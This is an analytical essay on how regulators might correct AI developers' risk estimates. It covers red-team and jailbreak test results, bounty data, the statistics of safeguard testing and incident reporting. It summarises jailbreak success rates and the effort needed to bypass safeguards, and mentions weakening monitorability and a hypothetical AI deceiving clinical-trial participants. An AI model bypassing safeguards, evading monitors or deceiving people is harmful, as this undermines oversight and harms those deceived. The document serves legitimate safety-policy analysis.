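Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a "safety margin". After the Amazon report, it accepted even more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic became more cautious after a failure, which is what a good correction should achieve, but it did so by adjusting the filter rather than an estimate of risk.

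OpenAI has also been moving towards safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

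In November OpenAI went further with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These stages look like the three business cases for a British public project. The optimism-bias uplift falls by a published amount from one business case to the next, but OpenAI has published no equivalent for its reviews.

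### Who checks the companies?

Each of the three companies wants to release its models and also decides whether their safeguards are good enough. In late 2026, two of them gave outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

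OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It signed up METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, to examine matters such as its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The evaluators work on site within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

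This is far more access than the Edinburgh tram's reviewers had. Conversations with employees could be especially useful, because an evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff is more likely to hear their private doubts.

But outsiders also warned tie that the tram's allowance was low, and tie kept it. The AI evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing their findings, which may be enough to change its mind, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Neither company has said that a critical report would raise its estimate of a model's risk by any particular amount, or that a favourable one would lower it.

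### The missing numbers

None of the published rules requires a developer to state the probability of a catastrophe as a number. The EU Code comes closest, because it calls for an estimate of probability and severity, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Most of the other rules focus on what a model can do and whether its safeguards seem adequate. This is understandable, because developers can test a model for hacking skills much more easily than they can estimate how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. But a regulator who wanted to apply a percentage correction, as HM Treasury does when it adds 66 per cent to a cost estimate, would often have no number to apply it to.

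The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, contained the closest thing to an explicit numerical correction. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts improvements in method. It planned to retest whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. The effective compute of a model that had only just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, and would still need to grow by another half to reach the dangerous level.

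Anthropic chose the sixfold buffer to cover the gap between tests and did not base it on a record of past errors. It dropped the figure when it rewrote the policy in 2024. Such a buffer wouldn't help if the company misjudged where the dangerous level was, and effective safeguards did not reduce the buffer.

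## How well can an AI developer show that its safeguards work?

Before a regulator gave credit for a safeguard, it would need to know how much harm the safeguard prevents. Nobody can observe that directly, but a developer can measure how hard it is for testers to get past the safeguard and then estimate how many real misusers would give up. The measurements have become fairly good, but using them to estimate the harm prevented still depends mostly on expert judgement.

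The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it can't do anything very dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to base the argument on its safeguards instead. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out how a hypothetical company might do this. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

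### From a test to an amount of harm

The company first decides how much expected harm it will accept, for example in deaths per year. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those someone misusing the model would make. A red team, people paid to attack a system to test it, then tries to get the model to answer these requests. The company records how long each tester spends and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the model would give without safeguards.

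This produces a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours spent, for example three requests after 10 hours and twelve after 50. The company adds time for account bans, which a separate team tests, and extends the curves beyond the hours it measured.

It then converts effort into harm with what Clymer and colleagues call an "uplift model". Here uplift means the help that AI gives a misuser, and has nothing to do with the Treasury's percentage. In simplified form:

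**extra harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance of success without AI)**

Someone's chance of causing a disaster with an AI model depends on how long they persist, and safeguards lower it by wasting their time. To use invented numbers, suppose ten amateurs a year try, and for each month of useful work with the model they spend two more months getting past its safeguards. After three months, they have made only one month's progress.

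| Time before giving up | People per year | Chance of success without AI | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.035 |

The model adds 0.172 successes a year without safeguards and 0.022 with them, so the safeguards prevent 87 per cent of the extra harm. This is much like a mitigation factor of 0.87 in the Green Book's method, except that it is based on something the company has measured.

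The other inputs are much less certain. If 30 people try instead of ten, every figure in the bottom row triples. The result also depends heavily on whether someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. If someone did, the safeguards would barely delay misusers, and the extra successes would go back up to 0.172, nearly eight times the company's estimate.

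| Step | What the company can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | Nothing | How much expected harm is acceptable |
| Write the requests | Nothing | Whether real misusers would ask for similar things |
| Test the safeguards | Hours spent and requests answered | Whether the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as misusers |
| Allow for bans | The delay a ban causes the test team | How much faster someone willing to break the law would be |
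| Extend the curves | Nothing | What testers would achieve with more time |
| Convert effort into harm | The model's performance on dangerous tasks | How many people would try, how long they would persist, and how much damage they would do |
| Respond after release | New ways past the safeguards | Whether the company can fix them in time |

For several of these judgements, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. They suggest cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms. For instance, doubling each of five inputs that are multiplied together would make the estimate 32 times as high.

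The company also promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary, and that the argument works badly for harms someone could cause within days or with only a few requests.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives more general advice. A developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them, list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or assess the developer's own. This is more demanding than asking a reviewer to confirm that a project has a risk plan, but the principles set no pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard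 for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

### What have testers found?

When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But jailbreaks had become much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

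The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's results, Davies put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the amount of work a company puts into its safeguards matters most. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward this work, but it also means a regulator can't assume one company's safeguards are as good as another's.

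The nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). FAR.AI tested each with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
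|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, calculated from the researchers' failure to find anything, so the true cost could be much higher. But the researchers left out more powerful attacks that adapt to a particular model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the test as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

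### Did outsiders agree with the developers?

A construction project's outturn eventually shows how wrong the estimate was. The nearest equivalent for a safeguard is the gap between what its developer reports and what outsiders find later. Claude Fable 5 has the fullest public record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published when the model was released in June, covers tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards by the company and several outside groups. Some of the outside groups tested an older model, Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards.

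| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 exchanges per run | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of a longer task |
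| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting earlier work | One success on a difficult task and some on simpler ones, nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No successes on a ransomware task |

Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The outside results mostly fit that description, but AISI made some progress within hours, while the public bounty produced two narrow successes in about 1,000 hours. The gap is smaller than it looks, because bounty participants had to complete whole tasks, whereas AISI's early success was on single questions. Anthropic also acknowledged that the participants lacked some tools that real attackers would have. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how the safeguards compared with others.

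Whether the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was a safeguard failure depends on what the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic classed it as minor because it reached only tasks that the company blocks as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her, reached a similar view, calling the behaviour "the model working as intended" in a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). That June, Anthropic also rejected a claim by another researcher. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

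Anthropic may well have been right both times, but it was judging its own product, and it would do so again under its draft scale for jailbreak severity. Reviewers could raise a jailbreak's calculated level but not lower it. However, a jailbreak would automatically get the lowest level if it gave an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would get the lowest level today. This rule is sensible, but a developer that wanted a low score would only have to convince itself that other tools were just as good.

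FAR.AI's later test supports the claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find. But the test took place in mid-July, after Anthropic had added a new filter, so it doesn't confirm what Anthropic said about the June version. The result also fits OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol as having its "most robust safety stack to date", quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

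None of this evidence gives a figure like a 52 per cent cost overrun, because developers and outsiders have rarely measured the same thing. FAR.AI notes that companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with the one before it. Anthropic did make one prediction that outsiders could check, which was that the safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. If developers regularly predicted how many hours of expert attack their safeguards would withstand, and AISI published how many they actually withstood, a regulator could start to estimate how optimistic each company tends to be.

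### How many clean tests are enough?

If a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 attempts, that is 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts if the safeguard never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

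Even that rate may not be low enough. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 10,000 times to get past a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the safeguard will face. Determined misusers look for the weakest point, so the average success rate of ordinary attempts does little to predict theirs. In FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 per cent of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 46 per cent of the expert-guided ones. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3 per cent and 77 per cent. A regulator that relied on the random tests would have underestimated the experts' success rate by a factor of 26 for Gemini and 12 for Grok.

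The upper bound also depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. The 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bounty produced no universal jailbreak and took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Dividing the same hours into fewer, longer attempts would raise the upper bound.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a universal jailbreak | Upper bound on the chance of finding one |
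|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Seven hours of work | 143 | 2% |
| A 40-hour week | 25 | 12% |

The bottom row describes a serious attacker better than the top row does, so the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Even 12 per cent may be too low, because many participants working for short periods probably learn less than one expert who spends a week on the problem. If 20 experts each had an independent 12 per cent chance of success in a week, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

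A developer could try to get around the limit by testing several safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates, but the result will be too low if the safeguards share a weakness, as with the petrol tank's shared sensor. If two safeguards each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and a tenth of those misses come from the same gap in their training data, about 1 request in 925 will get past both, rather than 1 in 10,000. Testing the complete system avoids this error, but the developer would again need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

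### How long does a result last?

A test of an AI safeguard can be out of date within weeks, whereas a ground survey for a bridge stays useful for years. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters about three weeks after releasing it. The successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5, with its own *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

A new version of a model isn't always safer than the last. Timm and colleagues found that expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. If xAI had reported only the biological result, its report would have been accurate but very misleading about Grok 4.5's safeguards as a whole.

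A safeguard can also become less effective even if it stays the same. After release, far more people look for ways around it, and they can share what they find. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of even the best-defended systems. Models may also become harder to supervise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening. Evidence that a monitor worked on last year's model is therefore a poor reason to give credit for using it on this year's model.

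Clymer and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the red team working for as long as the model is available. The company would update its risk estimate as the testers found new weaknesses, and restrict access if it couldn't fix them. This rule would stop a company from keeping credit for a plan that had already failed, as the Edinburgh tram's promoters did.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

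Some safeguards have clearly improved. The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours in AISI's tests is roughly fortyfold, and the same kind of expert did both tests. Anthropic's automated tester completed 73 per cent of its tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent on Fable 5. A regulator can see from either comparison that one model is much harder to misuse than another, without having to estimate how many people want to cause a disaster, which is the hardest part of the safety case.

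Anthropic's series is the weaker evidence of the two. The company trained the new filters on attacks from its automated testers, so some of the drop to 5 per cent may have happened only because the filters learned to recognise that kind of tester. The company in the example safety case mostly avoids this problem by not training its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except when it patches a weakness as it would after release.

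It is much harder for a developer to influence a test that an outsider designs and runs on several companies' models under the same conditions. The results can embarrass any of the four companies, and FAR.AI holds back some of its attacks, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. Even cheap tests that use random attacks seem to identify the right weaknesses. Across areas of misuse for Grok and Gemini, random and expert-guided attacks produced almost the same ranking of weak points, with a correlation of 0.93. Random tests can therefore show a regulator where a model's safeguards are weakest, even though they greatly understate how often an expert would succeed.

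Financial incentives can also make evidence more credible. In the example safety case, the company pays its red team large sums for getting past the safeguards, and the testers own no company shares that might tempt them to go easy on it. If skilled people spend months trying to win a large reward and fail, that is better evidence than a high score the developer gave itself. However, the reward has to be worth their time, because an unclaimed prize is very weak evidence if the best testers have stopped trying. Anthropic's private bounty was so difficult that the company switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

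## Could a correction to AI risk estimates be reduced in the same way?

A regulator with good evidence about a developer's safeguards would still need a rule for how much to reduce the correction. Nobody seems to have published such a rule, or even a proposal to raise developers' risk estimates by a set factor. But researchers have proposed several parts of such a scheme, so we can combine them and see where the scheme fails.

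The closest proposal is in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), which suggested that a government should cover AI disasters too large to insure and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. Experts would estimate the risk in a survey, and a developer would pay less if it reduced the risks covered by the survey. Respondents would receive payments designed to reward honest answers. Developers would also take part, but the government could leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The proposal is therefore meant to prevent biased estimates instead of correcting them.

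The research organisation SaferAI has worked on how to estimate AI risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an arrangement in which developers estimate their risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to produce the numbers by mapping scenarios and asking experts for probabilities where data are missing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to hacking, estimating the harm when attackers use little or no AI and then how much AI adds.

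Limits on risk give AI companies a motive to understate it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could use the uncertainty in risk estimation to produce artificially low estimates, and that regulators may have to make their own. Applying a standard correction to the companies' estimates would be another way to respond to this problem, and would take less work.

### Counting the same safeguard twice

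The Green Book's arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to AI risk estimates. The bridge's £50 million base cost left out the risk of bad ground, so the boreholes removed a risk that only the uplift had covered. An AI developer's estimate, however, normally describes the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied.

Suppose a model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards. The developer believes that its filters and monitoring prevent 99 per cent of this risk, so it reports 1 in 100,000. The regulator expects the developer's estimate to be optimistic and multiplies it by 20, which gives 1 in 5,000. That figure would be correct if the safeguards prevented only 80 per cent of the risk.

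The developer now presents the same filters as mitigation and asks for a smaller correction. A regulator copying the Green Book's scoring method might award a mitigation factor of 0.99. The correction would fall from ×20 to 1 + 19 × 0.01, or ×1.19, and the corrected risk would fall to 1 in 84,000. The filters would have lowered the risk figure twice, first in the developer's estimate and then in the correction. The smaller correction would also leave almost no allowance for the filters working less well than the developer thinks, which was the reason for having a correction.

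Several recent frameworks keep safeguards separate to avoid this kind of mistake. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) gives the effectiveness of controls its own term in the formula to prevent double counting. *Belief at Risk* (2026) multiplies an AI agent's risk before controls by one minus the controls' effectiveness, so controls that are 80 per cent effective leave 20 per cent of the risk. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls the risk before controls inherent risk and the risk after them residual risk, and counts a control towards residual risk only if someone has tested it.

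A regulator could do the same by correcting the risk before safeguards and then reducing it by its own estimate of how much they prevent. If it doubled the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 and judged that the safeguards prevent 95 per cent of that risk, the result would be 1 in 10,000, and each safeguard would count only once. The drawback is that the starting figure describes a product nobody intends to release. The developer can test the model with its filters off, but somebody still has to guess how many people would misuse it in that form.

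If the regulator corrects the residual estimate instead, only evidence that the estimate is less biased than usual should reduce the correction. Such evidence could be a record of accurate forecasts, or an outside team working out the risk from scratch and arriving at 1 in 90,000. A test of the filters counts only as a check on the claim that they prevent 99 per cent of the harm. If testers find that they prevent 95 per cent, the risk is 1 in 20,000, five times the developer's estimate.

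New safeguards are worthwhile even if the correction never changes. Suppose the developer adds monitoring that halves the remaining risk. Its own estimate falls to 1 in 200,000, and the corrected estimate also halves, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer already gets full credit for the monitoring, so HM Treasury's argument that reductions are needed to reward mitigation is much weaker here than it was for the bridge's boreholes.

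### What is half of ×20?

Suppose the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of death unacceptable above the same level, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). This limit is lenient for a catastrophe. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would exceed all of them even before any correction.

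With a ×20 correction, the risk is 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The developer then provides an independent re-estimate, and the regulator decides that this justifies removing half of the correction. The regulator could reasonably calculate that half in at least two ways.

A proportional rule works like the Green Book's formula. Multiplying by 20 adds 19 times the original estimate, so halving the correction adds 9.5 times the estimate and leaves a multiplier of 10.5. The corrected risk is then about 1 in 9,500, just over the limit. A logarithmic rule treats the correction as a series of multiplications and removes half of them. This leaves a multiplier of the square root of 20, about 4.5, and a corrected risk of about 1 in 22,400, well under the limit.

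| Share of the correction earned back | Proportional rule | Corrected risk | Logarithmic rule | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ×20 | 1 in 5,000 | ×20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 25% | ×15.3 | 1 in 6,600 | ×9.5 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 50% | ×10.5 | 1 in 9,500 | ×4.5 | 1 in 22,400 |
| 75% | ×5.8 | 1 in 17,400 | ×2.1 | 1 in 47,300 |
| 100% | ×1 | 1 in 100,000 | ×1 | 1 in 100,000 |

To get under the limit, the developer has to justify removing 53 per cent of the correction under the proportional rule but only 23 per cent under the logarithmic one. Construction uplifts are too small for the choice of rule to matter much. Halving a 66 per cent uplift leaves 33 per cent under the proportional rule and 29 per cent under the logarithmic one, a difference of about £2 million on the £50 million bridge.

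Each rule is right for a different kind of evidence. Suppose that after the re-estimate, the regulator thinks the developer's figure is equally likely to be accurate or 20 times too low. The regulator's estimate should then be the average of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, which is 10.5 in 100,000, so the proportional rule is correct. But suppose the ×20 corrected for two separate errors, in estimating how many people would attempt misuse and how well the filters work, and each made the estimate 4.5 times too low. If the new evidence rules out the second error, a correction of ×4.5 remains, so the logarithmic rule is correct.

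The regulator would need to choose the scale before it received any applications. Otherwise, a developer whose release depended on the choice could find a respectable argument for whichever scale suited it.

### Should the correction be a multiplier at all?

An older argument suggests that it shouldn't. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that an expert's tiny probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They calculated the overall risk like this:

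**overall risk = chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed**

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

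For the AI developer, suppose a flawed argument means that the safeguards do nothing, so the risk goes back to 1 in 1,000. A correction of ×20 then amounts to about a 19 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. That figure is plausible. If an argument has seven separate steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of containing a serious error, there is a 19 per cent chance of at least one such error.

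The two kinds of correction agree on this developer but not on others:

| Developer's estimate | Multiplied by 20 | With a 19% chance of a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,200 |

Under the multiplier, a developer can get below the limit by reporting a lower estimate, much as the German banks could lower their capital. A lower estimate hardly helps under the formula from Ord and colleagues, because the chance of a flaw sets a floor of about 1 in 5,300. To meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, the developer would have to reduce that chance to about 9 per cent.

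Ord and colleagues recommended having other people repeat the calculation and estimating the same risk with a different theory or model. If a second argument for safety were independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance of both failing would be 3.6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the first alone, and the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 22,000. But two arguments that rely on the same red team's results aren't independent. Where nobody has shown independence, *R-BED* uses the smaller of the two individual chances of failure as an upper bound on the chance that both fail. Here that is still 19 per cent, so the second argument wouldn't justify reducing the correction.

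Flaws of this kind occur even in careful work. Ord and colleagues describe a safety report for an American particle collider with a gap in its argument that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing about a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the assessment for the Large Hadron Collider was in error. When researchers repaired the American argument, however, the estimated risk was still less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the hardest number in the formula to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. AI developers have a small advantage over physicists here because they can switch off the safeguards and see what the model can do.

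### Conditions for a reduction

A regulator that still preferred a multiplier for its simplicity could use fixed credits to limit bargaining. It might halve the correction once if an independent re-estimate came within a factor of two of the developer's, and again for a good forecasting record. In the example, the correction would fall from ×20 to ×10 and then to ×5, giving corrected risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Nobody would have to choose between mitigation factors of 0.4 and 0.6, and the question of scale would be settled in advance. The regulator should also apply the correction to the higher of the two estimates. If the outside team arrived at 1 in 60,000, applying ×10 to the developer's lower figure would reward the developer for being wrong.

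Fixed credits work best where it is clear what qualifies. *R-BED* has four levels of assurance for a control: it exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have shown that it meets a target set beforehand, and an independent party has verified those tests. For severe or irreversible harms, a control receives credit only if it reaches at least the third level, and it is expected to reach the fourth.

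*R-BED* also uses the cautious end of the range for each test result. In its invented example, 12 out of 40 failures lead to harm without a control and 1 out of 80 with it. On the raw figures, the control appears to prevent 96 per cent of the harm. Comparing the high end of the range for the controlled tests with the low end for the uncontrolled ones gives only 59 per cent. A developer could raise that figure by running more tests, which is worth rewarding. But the credit for the control belongs in the risk estimate, where it replaces the developer's own figure, and shouldn't also reduce the correction.

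A floor would keep the correction from disappearing, and there is a particular reason to want one for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, which raised the point that risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause a disaster, so many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. If the listed scenarios account for half of the total risk, even a perfect estimate of them needs doubling. Testing the safeguards against those scenarios cannot remove that part of the correction.

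A minimum multiplier isn't enough, though. With a minimum of ×5, a developer that reported a risk of 1 in a million would get a corrected risk of 1 in 200,000. The regulator would also need to set a minimum for the reported risk or for the corrected risk. The second option would be more like the output floor for banks.

Outside reviewers should estimate the risk before they see the developer's estimate. If they have already seen "1 in 100,000", they may stay close to it, as planners seem to stay close to their first cost estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers consider making their own judgement of the remaining risk before they read the developer's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests giving different assessors different steps of a scenario. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that someone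 acquires the material and another the chance that they manage to release it. This would make it harder for any one person to steer the total.

Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it also sells services. The credit could also depend on how much the reviewers saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit, from a few weeks of testing with limited access to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. The lowest level might support a small credit for a re-estimate, but it would give little protection against a developer that was hiding something. Under an American bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed organisations would assess the safety frameworks of very large developers. They could also review re-estimates if they had staff who could estimate the risks.

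Every credit would need an expiry date, because a model's filters can change within weeks. *R-BED* treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation. The workshop participants generally preferred event-triggered updates to a fixed calendar alone. The trigger could be, for example, the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. A regulator could use both, ending the credit after six months or when the model or its safeguards changed, whichever came first.

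This would be hard to enforce. If the correction went back from ×5 to ×20, the corrected risk would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, putting a model with perhaps millions of users over the limit. The US government's action on Fable 5 shows that a state can force a withdrawal within days. But developers would know that a regulator might be reluctant to do this because a re-estimate was late.

### What could stand in for a catastrophe?

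The Basel multiplier goes up when a bank's trading losses exceed its forecasts too often. An AI regulator can't wait for equivalent evidence. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1 in 5,000 per year, the chance of ten years without one would be 99.8 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent if the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give the regulator almost no evidence about which estimate was right. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a basic problem for the field, since its models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them.

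A developer could provide evidence much sooner by forecasting before each outside test, with 90 per cent confidence, the minimum time its safeguards would hold. Over 20 independent tests, a well-calibrated developer should miss about twice. Suppose the regulator restored the full correction after five misses. A well-calibrated developer would have only a 4 per cent chance of losing its credit, while one whose "90 per cent" forecasts came true 70 per cent of the time would have a 76 per cent chance. The regulator would also have to reject forecasts that were too easy, because a developer that predicted ten minutes every time would never miss.

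Such a record covers only part of the estimate. A company may know how long its filters will hold but not how many people want to build a weapon. In the earlier example with two errors of ×4.5, good forecasts about the filters would justify removing only one of the errors. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which they call partial validation. For example, researchers could run a controlled study to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the figure used in the risk model.

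Smaller incidents could test more of the chain, because they involve real misusers. Ord and colleagues recommended checking whether a theory that predicts a rare disaster also predicts the right number of smaller ones. Suppose the developer's model predicts an average of two minor misuse incidents a year, and eight occur in one year. If the model were right, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 900, so the regulator would have good reason to raise the correction again.

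A low count is much harder to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) explains that incident databases can't measure risk unless we know how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported. Self-driving cars are a favourable case, since companies must report incidents and the distance driven is known. If a database records two incidents of chatbot misuse, the true number might be two or two hundred.

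Near misses are the evidence that most closely resembles the catastrophes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies report near misses and precursors, as other security-critical industries do. It treats an incident as evidence against the claims in a safety case. For instance, if a novice used a model to design and spread malware, that would weaken the claim that the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, even if the safety case never mentioned malware.

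*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for near misses. In its example, a misaligned AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the victims, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. A regulator restoring a correction would likewise have to work out from a small failure how large the danger had been.

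Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such warnings are rare, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones. Both problems apply to the correction. A developer could keep its credit by training its model to avoid embarrassing minor incidents, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Penalising incidents also discourages companies from reporting them. Participants in the workshop wanted legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith. One compromise would be for developers to lose part of their credit after an incident they report promptly, and all of it after one that someone else discovers.

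### Would reductions make developers safer?

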